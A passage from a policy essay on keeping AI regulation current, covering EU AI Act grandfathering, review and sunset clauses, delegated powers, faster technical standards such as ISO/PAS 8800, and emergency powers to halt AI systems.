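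The rule gives companies a reason to rush a product out before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged. For example, a hiring program might rank older applicants too low. If the repair counts as a significant change, the maker has to meet all the high-risk duties, but under this part of the law it may keep selling the faulty version without meeting them. The rule also rests on the assumption that an unchanged system stays as safe as it was, which Burton and McDermid reject. There is a fair argument for some protection of this kind, because without it a hospital might have to switch off a working scanner while the maker waits for an assessment. Two or three years of protection would meet that need.

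Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may also defend it, because a company that has built its compliance department around one threshold has little to gain from a better threshold. Gikay also reports that Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, suspects some large companies of talking up the dangers of AI to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

### Keeping rules up to date

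The mildest remedy is a review date. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model". This is easy to do and makes an agency responsible for raising the question, but the legislature can ignore the recommendation, and reviews work better when inaction also has a consequence.

If a rule expires on a fixed date, legislators have to defend it again or let it go. But a deadlocked legislature could let a good protection lapse, so it is much safer to put end dates on exemptions and permits, as Britain has done with its permits for driverless passenger services, than on the duties themselves. End dates also need to take effect unless legislators act to extend them. The EU gave the Commission its powers to adjust the AI Act for five years at a time, but they renew automatically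 unless Parliament or the member states object.

Those adjustments use delegated powers, under which a legislature lets an executive body change specified details of a law. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses or change the thresholds for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. For a computing threshold, this is clearly better than passing a new law. The Commission cannot add a ban this way, which is why the ban on sexual images took an act of Parliament and Council. That limit is sensible, because a ban restricts people's freedom and elected representatives should vote on it. Delegated powers can also weaken a law quietly. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where high-risk duties may be limited because product-safety law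 already gives equal protection. Few outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

Burton and McDermid place more hope in faster standards. They suggest publicly available specifications, which need less consensus than a full international standard, and want regulators to help write them so that rules and standards stay consistent. Burton's own ISO/PAS 8800 is one such specification. A specification that experts revise every year or two could keep up with pedestrian detectors, but hardly with frontier models. And when a committee works faster, fewer outsiders have time to read its drafts, which makes the ombudsman's request for openness more pressing.

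Only emergency powers are quick enough for dangers that develop within days. California's motor vehicle department used such a power when it barred Waymo from freeways the day after one of the company's cars drove around police vehicles. In Europe, the AI Office can have AI systems it supervises withdrawn or recalled. SB 53 requires companies to report critical incidents to the state within days, but it gives the office that receives the reports no power to halt the model. Adding such a power would be worth the risk of misuse if the law named the conditions for using it, limited each order to a few weeks and let the company challenge it in court. The office would also need staff who understand the models it might halt.
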